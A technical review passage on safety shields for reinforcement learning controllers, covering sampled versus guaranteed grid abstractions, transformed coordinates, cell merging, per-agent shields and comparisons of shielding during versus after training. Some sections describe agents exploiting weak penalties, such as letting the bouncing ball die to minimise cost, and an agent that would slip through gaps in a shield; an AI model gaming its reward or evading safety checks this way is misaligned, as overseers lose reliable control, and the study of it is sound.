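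Using one radius for all variables caused a worse problem in Goorden and colleagues' model of a storm water pond. In dry weather the rain intensity is exactly zero, but the shared radius gives it the same uncertainty as the water levels. The bounds quickly grew too large to store as integers. With separate bounds from the exact formula, Tiga took two minutes on a laptop to find a safe strategy for the next five hours. For six hours, it ran out of memory even with 200 GB. They leave the bouncing ball to future work because their method assumes that the environment changes mode only at decision points, and a ball can land at any time.

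### Widening each simulation

Widening each simulation, as Donzé and Maler did, is a middle way between sampling alone and full reachability analysis. *Guaranteed Control of Sampled Switched Systems using Semi-Lagrangian Schemes* (Le Coënt and Fribourg, 2019) does this with Euler simulations from the nodes of a grid.

Suppose two balls in free flight start with heights that differ by a and velocities that differ by b. Gravity changes both velocities equally, so after 0.1 seconds the velocities still differ by b, and the heights differ by at most a + 0.1b. If a and b are both at most r, then both differences are at most 1.1r after 0.1 seconds. This is the 10% growth mentioned earlier, and it gives a Lipschitz constant L of 1.1 when distance means the largest difference in any coordinate.

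In a cell with sides of 0.02, every state is within 0.01 of the centre along each axis. One simulation from the centre is enough, because a box that extends 0.011 in every direction from the simulation's endpoint is guaranteed to contain all the successors. This takes a sixteenth of the simulations needed with n = 4. The box adds a few false transitions, because the real successors fill only 83% of it.

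Bounding each coordinate separately gives a slightly tighter box. The uncertainty in velocity doesn't grow, so the box can be 0.022 by 0.02, and the real successors fill 91% of it. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, call this kind of rule a growth bound. Growth bounds are a standard way to build a finite model that contains every real transition.

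A bounce makes the bound unusable. If two balls falling at 8 m/s start a tenth of a millimetre apart and only one of them lands within the period, the gap grows from 0.0001 to 16.6, so L would have to be at least 166,000. Widening by that factor would make the box far larger than the whole grid, and starting the balls closer together makes the factor larger still. The threshold for hitting has the same effect. A hit speeds up a ball falling at 1 m/s to 4 m/s if the ball is at a height of 4 metres, but not if it is a millimetre lower, which already requires an L of 3,000.

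An engineer who knows where the jumps are can treat the cases separately. The ball lands within the period if p + 0.1v is at most 0.049. The boundary between landing and not landing is a straight line, so if all four corners of a cell are on the same side, the whole cell is on that side. The 4-metre threshold already lies on a cell boundary.

It remains to bound how far apart two balls can get if both bounce and keep the same share of their speed. A ball must leave the ground at 8.9 m/s to climb back to 4 metres, so it must land at 10.4 m/s or more if the bounce is the worst possible. L is less than 3 for balls that land this fast, and slower landings don't matter because the game already counts those balls as lost. The final height and velocity both increase steadily with the random factor, so simulating the factors 0.85 and 0.97 and drawing one box around both widened endpoints covers everything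 in between. Cells that the landing line crosses need a box for each case.

This would restore the guarantee for the ball, but every step relied on the equations for this particular system.

### Estimating the bound from data

When the equations are unknown or too complicated to analyse, the growth bound has to come from data. In *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022), Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues compute it from recorded runs. They find the smallest bound that fits all the runs with some margin, and prove how many runs are enough for it to hold over the whole state space with a chosen confidence. That number depends on a Lipschitz constant, which they estimate with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values observed to the largest value possible.

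Samari and colleagues sort such methods by the guarantee they give. For systems without randomness, the differences are as follows.

| Basis of the guarantee | What the user must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples alone | Independent samples | The model may be wrong for a small share of states |
| Lipschitz constant and random samples | A valid constant | A small chance that the whole model is wrong |
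| Lipschitz constant and a grid of samples | A valid constant and a fine enough grid | Nothing, if the constant is valid |
| Known structure, such as monotonicity | Proof that the system has it | Nothing, if the structure holds |

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in both Lipschitz methods. Known structure can reduce it, but fewer systems qualify.

*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems whose noise has known limits, and combines the bounds from all the samples. In the canoe example, L is 1.2, and drifting takes the canoe from 20 metres to 24 and from 30 to 36. A canoe at 25 metres is 5 metres from both starting points, so it must end up within 6 metres of both 24 and 36. Only 30 metres satisfies both conditions, and this is the correct position.

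If the user overestimates L as 2, the same two samples place the canoe between 26 and 34 metres. This range is less precise but still correct, and Sağlam and colleagues confirm that overestimating the constant preserves the guarantee. If the user underestimates L as 1, the first sample puts the canoe at 29 metres or less and the second at 31 or more. This contradiction reveals the error, but samples further from where the underestimate fails might not contradict each other.

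Sağlam and colleagues prove that their enclosing sets can only shrink as samples arrive, so the region in which the controller is sure to succeed can only grow. In Coshy's sampled game, by contrast, added points can only shrink the safe region. With too few samples, the first method can therefore leave out safe states, while Coshy can include unsafe ones.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the noise has known limits. It uses widened samples to bound the transition probabilities, and guarantees a minimum probability of success with a chosen confidence. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, November 2026) turned this line of work into a general tool. The tool needs a Lipschitz constant and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. It returns a single policy instead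 of a shield, and its safety guarantees cover a fixed number of steps.

In DARSY's pendulum example, the constants are part of the model file. With these constants, for example, an error of 0.01 in the angle and 0.02 in the angular velocity can grow to at most 0.0135 and 0.035, respectively, in one step. According to Badings and colleagues, users can get such constants from expert knowledge or from worst-case reasoning about a partly known model. Estimating them from observations alone requires further assumptions about how smooth the system is.

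The bouncing ball shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose an engineer simulates hits on 1,000 pairs of balls, all falling at 1 m/s, at random heights between 2 and 11 metres. The balls in each pair start a millimetre apart. With a probability of about 90%, no pair straddles the 4-metre threshold. In that case, every pair also ends a millimetre apart, and the engineer estimates L as 1. A model built on this estimate could lack dangerous transitions despite its stated confidence level. Like sampling the cells, estimating L can miss a thin strip between the samples.

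### The case for each side

The strongest argument for guaranteed methods is that engineers can see their errors. If the enclosing sets are too large, the shield forbids too much or no shield exists, whereas a transition missed by sampling gives no warning. The guarantee also holds for every agent, every safe starting state and runs of any length, none of which testing can cover completely.

The computing time may matter less than it seems to in the comparison. An engineer builds the shield once, before the system runs, and 41 hours is short compared with most engineering projects. The 7.2 million set computations are also independent, so 100 similar computers could finish them in about 25 minutes.

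Supporters of sampling can reply that many systems have no guaranteed alternative. The guaranteed tools need equations they can analyse or a valid Lipschitz constant, and a simulator with thresholds and external code may provide neither. Even where a tool applies, it can be too slow. Sampling took over five hours for the oil pump. If a guaranteed method were again 130 times slower, it would need 29 days, and its proof would still cover only the model.

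Engineers could combine the two methods by building the shield from samples and then checking, for each safe cell and allowed action, that a set enclosing all the reachable states stays within the safe cells. On the grid that Coshy uses for the ball, only about 3% of the cells contain states from which the ball can land within one period. For almost all the other cells, a single widened simulation per action would be enough, so the more demanding set computations could be kept for the landings. A failed check wouldn't prove that the shield is unsafe, because the enclosing set might include states that the system can't reach, but it would show which cells to sample more densely. Brorholt and colleagues list the formal verification of finished shields as future work.

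## Making the grid smaller: transformed coordinates, merged cells and several agents

Simulation and set-based analysis both repeat their work for every cell and action, so using far fewer cells saves a lot of time. Enlarging the cells alone often leaves no safe cells, because the borders of a rectangular grid cut across the system's motion. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) keep the cells large but change the coordinates so that the borders follow the motion.

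### Mapping back, simulating and mapping forward

Let f be a function that converts a state into new coordinates, such as distance and angle instead of x and y. The grid covers the new coordinates, while the simulator still works in the old ones. To find where a point t in the new coordinates can go under action a, a program takes three steps:

1. It maps t back to the original state, or to all the original states if several share those coordinates.
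2. It simulates one decision period.
3. It maps the result forward with f and records the cell it falls in.

As a formula, this is

δ_T(t, a) = f(δ_S(f⁻¹(t), a))

where δ_S gives the possible next states in the original coordinates and δ_T gives them in the new ones. When the controller runs, it converts the current state with f and looks up the allowed actions.

The safety proof hardly changes. If the system is in state s, mapping f(s) back gives a set of states that includes s. The full set of successors therefore includes the real next state, and the shield allows the action only if that state's cell is safe. The proof still depends on finding every transition, so sampling a few points per cell loses the guarantee here too.

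The paper states its theorem for any transformation f, but the theorem needs a stricter condition when f gives several states the same coordinates. The paper initially treats a cell as safe if each of its points comes from at least one acceptable state, so an unacceptable state with the same coordinates would also count as safe. Requiring every state that maps into the cell to be acceptable prevents this. The three case studies are unaffected because their transformations never give two states the same coordinates.

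### The ball in energy and velocity

For a ball of one kilogram, the mechanical energy in joules is

E = 9.81p + v²/2

and it stays constant in free flight. A ball 6 metres up and rising at 2 m/s has 60.9 joules. A tenth of a second later it is at 6.15 metres and rising at 1.02 m/s, and it still has 60.9 joules.

If the grid uses height and velocity, the opponent can move the ball to a slightly lower or slower state in the same cell after every period. These moves drain the ball's energy in mid-air, so the cells have to be tiny to keep the loss small. The opponent gains nothing from such moves if the grid uses energy instead of height, because the ball stays in the same energy interval during free flight.

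Energy also largely determines whether the ball is in danger. The ball needs 39.2 joules to reach 4 metres, where the player can hit it. The worst bounce keeps only 72% of the energy, so the ball must land with about 54.3 joules to guarantee that it reaches 4 metres again. The grid also needs velocity, because height depends on both energy and velocity. For example, a ball with 45 joules could be above or below 4 metres.

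The new grid has 650 cells, compared with 520,000 for a similar shield in the original coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues computed the new shield in 1.3 seconds and compare this with 19 minutes, which was the time for a grid of 3.6 million cells in the 2023 experiments. A grid of 900,000 cells took 2 minutes and 14 seconds in those experiments, so a fairer comparison would probably give a speed-up closer to 100 than to 900.

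Brorholt and colleagues later repeated the experiment in UPPAAL Coshy by adding the two conversion functions to the model. Their grid had 1,300 cells, made from 25 energy intervals, 26 velocity intervals and the two locations. The query took 5 seconds, compared with 218 seconds for the original grid of 1,430,000 cells.

Energy and height would be a poor choice of coordinates, because they don't reveal whether the ball is rising or falling. Just after a bounce, the opponent can treat the rising ball as a falling one, so it lands again and loses more energy. By repeating this, the opponent can make the ball stop bouncing before it gets back to 4 metres, so the computation marks every cell unsafe.

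### A satellite and a balancing pole

The satellite that has to avoid several discs must also stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. In each period it can keep its distance, or increase or reduce it by 1%. The shield needed 176,400 cells and took 2 minutes and 41 seconds to compute in x and y coordinates, compared with 27,300 cells and 10 seconds in angle and distance.

The polar grid is also more accurate around the central obstacle. The x-y grid marks a wide ring around it as unsafe, although a satellite there could safely keep its distance. The reduction in cells is much smaller than for the ball because the obstacles still require fine cells. Each obstacle has a tapering region behind it where the satellite can no longer go straight ahead, and the edges of that region don't follow the polar grid.

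In the third case, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole within 0.21 radians (12 degrees) of upright. As before, the grid covers only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The researchers knew of no useful conserved quantity, so they derived the new coordinates from a rough shield.

They started with the 20 × 20 grid that has no safe cells. Stopping the computation after three rounds gave a shield that guarantees safety for only three steps, but its boundaries already had roughly the right shape. For each angle, they took the midpoint between the upper and lower boundaries and fitted a cubic polynomial to these midpoints:

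q(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ

When the pole leans 0.2 radians to one side, q(θ) is about −2, so the middle of the safe band is an angular velocity of 2 radians per second back towards upright. The new second coordinate, ω − q(θ), is the distance from this middle. Using it flattens the curved boundaries, so the grid needs 400 cells instead of 900.

The time saved was only about a quarter of a second, so the case is useful mainly for showing how to find coordinates without insight into the physics. A bad fit would waste cells but couldn't invalidate the safety proof, because any polynomial q gives coordinates that the program can convert back exactly.

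Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields in old and new coordinates looked alike, so the savings are approximate. The smaller shields didn't hurt performance. Agents trained in the original coordinates averaged 36.6 hits with the ball under the new shield and 37.6 under the old one. In the satellite model, the average reward for reaching targets rose from 0.79 to 1.50, probably in part because the new shield leaves more room around the central obstacle.

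### Merging cells after solving the game

Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so a finished shield can take up much less memory. The algorithm CAAP ("Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings"), which Brorholt and colleagues published with Coshy, merges cells into rectangular regions. A region may grow only under three rules:

- All its cells allow the same set of actions.
- It doesn't overlap a region that the algorithm has already fixed.
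- It doesn't cut an existing region in two: whatever remains of that region must be a rectangle or nothing.

Without the last rule, the leftovers of a cut region could need several new rectangles, and the total number of regions might rise. The algorithm starts at the lower corner of an unassigned region and extends the region one step at a time in a randomly chosen dimension. If a step would cut a neighbour in two, the algorithm tries extending further to absorb the piece causing the problem. When the region can't grow in any dimension, the algorithm fixes it and starts the next.

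This greedy procedure doesn't always find the fewest regions. A second program arranges the regions into a decision tree, which may require splitting some of them again. The user can then run CAAP on the tree to shrink it further, but most of the reduction comes from the first pass.

| Shield | Cells | Regions | Time to build the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
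| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Merging produces a shield that fits on a small embedded computer, but it makes building the shield take longer. The program must still simulate every cell and solve the whole game before CAAP can run, and CAAP adds running time. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions in every state, so it is as safe as the original and keeps any mistakes that sampling introduced.

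Merging cells reduces memory by less than it reduces the number of entries, because a region has to store its borders and a cell in a regular grid doesn't. The ball's shield takes about 360 kilobytes at two bits per cell. The merged version has 481 times fewer entries, but at nine bytes per region it takes about 27 kilobytes, which is 13 times smaller.

Merging works well together with new coordinates. CAAP reduced the 1,300-cell shield for the ball to 79 regions.

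### Cells of several sizes

Another way to use fewer cells is to mix cell sizes. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* uses several grids, or layers, each with cells twice as wide as those in the next finer layer and twice as much time between decisions. The algorithm tries the coarsest layer first and computes transitions in a finer layer only for states that no coarser layer has shown to be safe in the current round.

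The rounds alternate between layers, so a coarse cell can count as safe even if it leads to an area that requires fine cells. An earlier algorithm finished each layer before starting the next, so it could use coarse cells only where the controller could stay among them forever.

In a test on a boost converter, the finest of six layers divided the acceptable range of states into 800 × 800 cells, and the coarsest into 25 × 25. The two coarsest layers covered most of the safe region, and fine cells were needed mainly near its edge. Adding layers helped at first, but with eight or more the algorithm found no safe region. The earlier algorithm already failed with five layers.

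The longer periods leave more time for a violation to occur unnoticed between decisions. In the coarsest of the six layers, decisions are 2 time units apart instead of 0.0625.

### A shield for each agent

When a system has several agents, each one adds dimensions to the grid. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid this by building a separate shield for each agent from a projection of the state onto the few variables that agent can observe.

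The difficulty is coordinating the agents. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A shield that can't observe the other agent has to forbid 1, which also rules out the safe combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second agent guarantees that it will always choose 0, the first can choose freely. But if each only assumes, without a guarantee, that the other will choose 0, both may choose 1.

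Brorholt and colleagues prevent such circular reasoning by putting the agents in a fixed order. Each agent has its own safety requirement and may assume only that the agents before it meet theirs. If every agent has a shield under these assumptions, and the shields together always allow at least one joint action, the whole system is safe. The agents don't need to communicate while they run.

The main example extends the cruise control to a line of ten cars, nine of them controlled. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A crash stops both cars. A car with another controlled car behind it can't guarantee its own safety alone, because a crash from behind would leave it unable to control the distance ahead. The order therefore runs from back to front, and each car assumes that the one behind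 won't hit it.

If each car has 16 possible speeds and each gap between cars has 199 possible lengths, one agent's shield covers about 51,000 combinations. A shared shield for three cars covers 162 million, and one for ten cars covers more than 10³². The researchers stopped computing a shared shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, computing the shared shield took 78 minutes, while computing separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, they computed a single car's shield in 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

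The second example is a chemical plant with ten storage units. None may overflow, and the two that supply consumers must not run empty either. One of these two can't avoid running empty on its own, because its outside supplier is too small to meet peak demand. The researchers therefore required every unit to stay above empty, so that units further along could draw on the earlier ones. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

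The guarantees also simplify learning. Once the car behind can't cause a crash, a car's situation depends only on the traffic ahead, so the agents can train one at a time from front to back. The total distance between cars, which the agents learn to minimize, fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving under the shields. The best unshielded agents reached 16,854, but by driving very close together, at some risk of a crash.

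In both examples, the researchers chose the guarantees by hand, a choice they call "an art". Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice by searching through short logical formulas. They also drop the fixed order and instead use a program to check all the agents' guarantees together, so two guarantees can depend on each other without circular reasoning.

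In one of the six environments Adalat and colleagues test, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. Unless the others promise to stay on the plates, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors. The promises make useful joint behaviour possible again, but checking them covers the states of the whole system, combined with a monitor for each promise. The method therefore does not avoid the growth in states that motivated separate shields.

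### Larger cells and sparse samples

Larger cells make sampling riskier because the same number of supporting points per cell leaves wider gaps between them. On the ball's energy grid, n = 4 leaves gaps of 1.33 joules, equivalent to 14 centimetres of height. On a height grid with cells of 2 centimetres, the gaps are less than 1 centimetre.

But a smaller grid also leaves time to simulate more points per cell. With n = 100, each cell has 10,000 points, so the 650 cells and two actions need 13 million simulations. That is about as many as Coshy needed for its large grid with n = 3, and the points would be at least as close together. For the same density of points, larger cells are more cautious, because one unsafe outcome at any point in a cell forbids the action throughout that cell.

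New coordinates can also move a threshold away from the cell borders. The original grids have a border at 4 metres, the lowest height at which a hit works. In energy and velocity, this threshold becomes the curve E = 39.24 + v²/2, which passes through the middle of cells. Brorholt and colleagues report costs and rewards for the transformed shields but no count of unsafe runs, so their results don't show whether this affects safety in practice.

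Using sampled transitions in the layered method would be more dangerous. That method relies on overapproximation to justify skipping the finer cells within any coarse cell it finds safe. If sampling missed an unsafe transition from a coarse cell, the algorithm could classify the cell as safe and never check the finer ones. Sampling coarse cells as densely as fine ones would reduce this risk, but it would give up much of the computational saving.

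When several agents have separate shields, one missing transition can also undermine the other agents' guarantees. If the rear car's shield allows a crash, the assumption behind the shield of the car ahead no longer holds. Copies of the same shield would repeat the flaw in every controlled car. Brorholt and colleagues ran their multi-agent experiments on models that were already discrete and leave continuous systems to future work.

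## Learning experiments: shields during training, after training, and penalties instead

A shield that takes little computation to build is still of little use if the controller under it performs badly. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues used UPPAAL Stratego to compare unshielded agents with agents that had a shield during training (pre-shielded) or only afterwards (post-shielded). During training, only a penalty discouraged the unshielded and post-shielded agents from unsafe behaviour.

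The experiments used five models: the bouncing ball, the random walk, the cruise control, the boost converter and the oil pump. The penalty for a safety violation during training was 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. Each training was repeated ten times, each agent was evaluated on 1,000 runs, and the results were averaged. The reported cost excludes the penalty and measures only the task, such as the number of hits for the ball or the accumulated oil volume for the pump.

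Most of the results are in charts, which show a similar pattern across the models. Unshielded agents trained with a low penalty had the lowest costs but violated safety. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. Agents shielded during training performed better than agents shielded only after training.

### What a penalty changes

The ball example shows why an unshielded agent can have such a low reported cost. In the 2023 model, a run ends when the ball is dead, so the agent incurs the penalty once and needs no more hits. Keeping the ball bouncing for 120 seconds takes about 35 hits, each with a cost of 1. If the penalty is 0 or 10, letting the ball die therefore gives the lowest total cost. The evaluation ignores the penalty, so the reported cost of this strategy is zero.

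With a penalty of 100 or 1,000, the agent earns more reward by keeping the ball bouncing, but it still gains by skipping a hit if the added risk is below about 1% for a penalty of 100, or 0.1% for 1,000. A test of 1,000 runs can easily miss failures rarer than 0.1%.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a different learning algorithm and also found that a penalty didn't end violations. Their agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Over five training runs, the unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava until the end. Agents under shields with a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1% had few violations and earned high rewards early on. However, these violations happened during training, when agents still try out actions, so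 a finished agent might fail less often.

### Why a late shield hurts performance

A post-shielded agent learns its strategy without the shield. Suppose Ego has learned to close in on Front at high speed and brake late. The shield forces it to brake earlier, but Ego speeds up again as soon as the shield allows it, so the shield soon has to intervene again. A pre-shielded agent trains under these restrictions and can learn a way of driving that suits them.

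The pre-shielded agent also has less to learn. Brorholt and colleagues found that its strategy for the ball was much simpler than the post-shielded agent's, because it never explored the unsafe states, and that its training converged faster. More training could make up for the post-shielded agent's slower convergence, but it wouldn't correct a strategy learned without accounting for the shield.

When a post-shield rejects an action, several others may be allowed. For example, if Ego may not accelerate, it might still be allowed to hold its speed or brake. Brorholt and colleagues tested four ways of making this choice in the cruise control. The agent had trained on 12,000 runs with a penalty of 10, and they used another 4,000 runs to optimise the choice.

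| How the action is chosen | Cost | Change in cost | Interventions | Change in interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 11,371 | – | 13.50 | – |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 | −15.3% |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 | +29.1% |
| By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 | +7.8% |
| Pre-shielded agent | 6,912 | −39.2% | – | – |

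The paper reports the change in cost for the agent's own preference as −1.1%, but the cost is higher than the baseline, so the minus sign must be a misprint.

Optimising the choice for cost closes only 14% of the gap between the random choice and the pre-shielded agent, probably because it affects only the decisions at which the shield intervenes, and the agent follows its original plan everywhere else. The shield also intervenes more often, probably because the lowest-cost allowed action keeps Ego close to Front, where the agent's next choice is more likely to be unsafe.

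The agent's own second choice was no better than a random one. The agent ranks actions by their estimated future cost, and it learned those estimates without a shield. For example, its estimate for holding speed assumes that Ego can accelerate at any time afterwards.

These numbers come from one model and one penalty, so the 39% may not be typical. The ranking is better supported, since Brorholt and colleagues report it for the other models too.

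### A learner that would gain from a gap in the shield

In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents for the ball in Coshy and penalized only hits. Without a shield, the agent learned never to hit, and the ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. Choosing at random among the actions the shield allowed kept the ball bouncing but used more hits than necessary. The agent trained under the shield averaged 34.6 hits (± 0.6), and none of its 10,000 test runs failed.

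The unshielded agent is a weak baseline because nothing in its training discouraged it from letting the ball stop. The penalised agent from 2023 is a better comparison, and it needed about 48 hits and still wasn't safe. The two models differ slightly, but the shielded agent's 13 fewer hits suggest that the shield made it more efficient as well as safer.

The run is also a useful test of the shield. A stopped ball needs no more hits, so this learner would have used fewer hits if it had found a way past the shield and let the ball stop. But it could only exploit a gap that it came across during training, and it might never have come across a very rare one.

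### When the shield forbids too much

The 2024 study of transformed coordinates shows that a shield can also make an agent worse. Brorholt and colleagues trained agents without a shield, with a shield built in the original coordinates, and with one built in the new coordinates. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for agents that learned in the original coordinates.

| Model | Measure | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
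|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Reward (higher is better) | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Bouncing ball | Hits (lower is better) | 39.9 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Balancing pole | Penalties for drifting away (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite's reward fell by 30% under the original shield, likely because that shield was too cautious around the central obstacle. The need to stay safe can't explain the loss, because the agent under the transformed shield earned more than either of the others.

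The results are less clear for the other two models. The table has no measure of how much agents vary from one training run to the next, so a difference of one hit between the two shields for the ball could be due to chance. For the pole, all the agents performed almost perfectly.

The new coordinates helped only in building the shield. When the agents also learned in those coordinates, the satellite's reward under the transformed shield fell from 1.50 to 1.18, and the number of hits rose from 36.6 to 39.1. The pole agents' penalties were zero to three decimal places, with or without a shield.

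A theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, helps to explain when a shield reduces performance. It concerns safety filters, which check each action that an agent proposes and replace the unsafe ones. A perfect filter changes an action only if the system could no longer be kept safe after it. It therefore never corrects a safe strategy, and it keeps every other strategy safe, so the best strategy under the filter performs as well as the best safe strategy without it.

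The theorem applies only if the same filter is active during and after training. It doesn't cover a post-shield, which is added only after training, because correcting the best unrestricted strategy doesn't necessarily produce the best safe one. The theorem also describes what learning converges to, so an agent with little training could still do worse than the best safe strategy.

Grid shields are imperfect filters. They forbid some harmless actions, as the satellite's original shield did, and a sampled shield may allow some unsafe ones. *FAITH* (2026), which trains agents through a learned filter, has the same limitation. It includes a similar result for perfect filters, but notes that this isn't a guarantee for its own filter, which is only an approximation.

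### Tests by other groups

The Aalborg experiments use small models, a single learning tool and the same simulated system for building the shield, training and testing. Robotics researchers have made similar comparisons with other learning algorithms, larger systems and, in one case, a real drone. They use safety filters instead of grid shields, so their results are relevant to when to add protection but have little relevance to sampling.

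In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained agents in four ways without a filter, then tested them with and without one. They trained a fifth kind of agent with the filter in place. Each kind was trained five times and played 31,200 simulated games.

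| Training | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| With the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 90.0% |

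Adding the filter after training made all four kinds of agent safer but hardly improved their play. Wu and colleagues explain that these agents keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts them often. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training lowered performance. The best agents trained without it won 68.1% of their games unfiltered but only 46.0% with the filter, compared with 77.5% for those trained with it.

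This agrees with the Aalborg finding and is strong evidence about when to apply a shield. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the filter is a neural network without a guarantee. Even the agents that trained with it broke a safety rule in a tenth of their games.

The advantage was smaller in an earlier drone experiment. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a small drone follows a figure of eight that extends slightly beyond the permitted area. The score measures how closely the drone follows the path, with a maximum of 250 in simulation. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty scored 222 when they flew freely and 200 when a filter corrected them. Agents trained with the filter scored 214 under it, so at least 14 of the 22 points that the first group lost under the filter were avoidable.

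A well-chosen penalty recovered most of those points. With a penalty of 0.1 per violation, agents trained without the filter scored 210 when run with it. With a penalty of 1 they scored only 199, and with larger penalties training didn't converge. Scores varied by about 14 points in each group, so the remaining 4-point difference is small. The order was the same on the real drone, where average scores were 264 without a penalty, 312 with one and 316 after training with the filter, but each average comes from only five flights.

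Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered the agent's actions during training, penalised it for each correction, and started every training run from a state that the filter could keep safe. Together, these changes cut the share of simulated training steps that broke a limit from 67% with the best penalty to 0.2%, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. A post-shield can't reduce violations during training, which matters most if the agent trains on a real machine.

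Filtering during training also makes it unclear which action to credit for a result when the agent proposes one and the filter carries out another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the action carried out, since otherwise the agent learns about actions that never happened. The drone agents instead learned from the action they had proposed, in effect treating the filter as part of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections can bias learning. The Aalborg pre-shield avoids the problem because the agent chooses only among allowed actions, so its choice is never replaced.

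Agents that train with a safety filter can come to depend on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from drone agents that had trained with it, the agents' score fell from 214 to 31. Increasing the penalty for corrections tenfold prevented this drop, and the agents averaged 211 with or without the filter. However, even these agents broke the safety limits without it.

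## Case studies with precomputed shields: cruise control, a power converter and an oil pump

Three of the five models in the 2023 experiments come from engineering: a cruise control, a boost converter and an oil pump. Brorholt and colleagues computed each shield once, before any agent used it, using a desktop processor and 33 GiB of memory. The table gives the computing time for each grid and number of supporting points.

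| Model | γ | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 1 min 50 s, start unsafe | not reported | not reported |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 min 16 s | 23 min 3 s | 35 min 55 s |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s | 1 min 50 s, start unsafe | 3 min 30 s, start unsafe |
| Boost converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 18 min 11 s |
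| Boost converter | 0.01 | 7 million | 15 min 48 s | 38 min 26 s | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 3 min 7 s, start unsafe | not reported | not reported |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min 15 s | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 23 min |

Whenever the start state was safe in the game, a random agent completed a million runs under the shield without a failure, which puts an upper bound of about one in 189,000 runs on the failure rate. The three models differ a lot in how long a run lasts and how the disturbances behave, so the practical meaning of this bound differs between them.

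### Cruise control

The grid for the cruise control has three dimensions: Ego's speed, Front's speed and the distance between the cars. As in the 2015 model, both cars can accelerate, hold their speed or brake, and Ego must avoid a crash whatever Front does. The goal is to minimise the distance between the cars, added up over 120 seconds.

The sampled shield replaces the hand-designed safety strategies of earlier studies, such as the 2015 strategy with its integer distance, but it lacks their proof of safety. Brorholt and colleagues include a picture of the shield when Ego is standing still. If Front is close, or is reversing towards Ego at high speed, Ego has to reverse too. In a second zone, Ego may stand still, but accelerating could lead to a crash.

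Such zones follow from the numbers in Aalborg University's description of the 2015 model. Suppose Front is reversing at its top speed of 10 m/s, and the distance has to stay above 5 metres. If Ego starts reversing at once from a standstill, it needs 5 seconds to match Front's speed, and the distance shrinks by 25 metres in that time. At 30 metres or less, Ego can therefore no longer keep the distance above 5 metres. Between 30 and 40 metres it has to reverse, because standing still for one more second would reduce the distance by another 10 metres. Between 40 and 52 metres it may stand still but not accelerate, and beyond 52 metres all three actions are safe.

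With γ = 1, the game had no safe strategy from the start state. After every decision, the opponent can pick the worst state in the current cell. On this grid, this can bring the cars up to a metre closer together and raise their closing speed by up to 2 m/s. Halving γ halves both effects, which was enough to produce a shield.

The test runs are good evidence about ordinary traffic but weaker evidence about a hostile driver, because Front drives at random in the test instead of acting as an adversary, as it does in the game. Front has to brake for 15 seconds in a row to go from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s in reverse. If it chooses each of its three actions equally often, once per second, the chance that any given 15 consecutive choices are all "brake" is about 1 in 14 million. A million runs of 120 seconds would contain about seven such series, and Front would rarely be at full speed with Ego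 close behind when one began.

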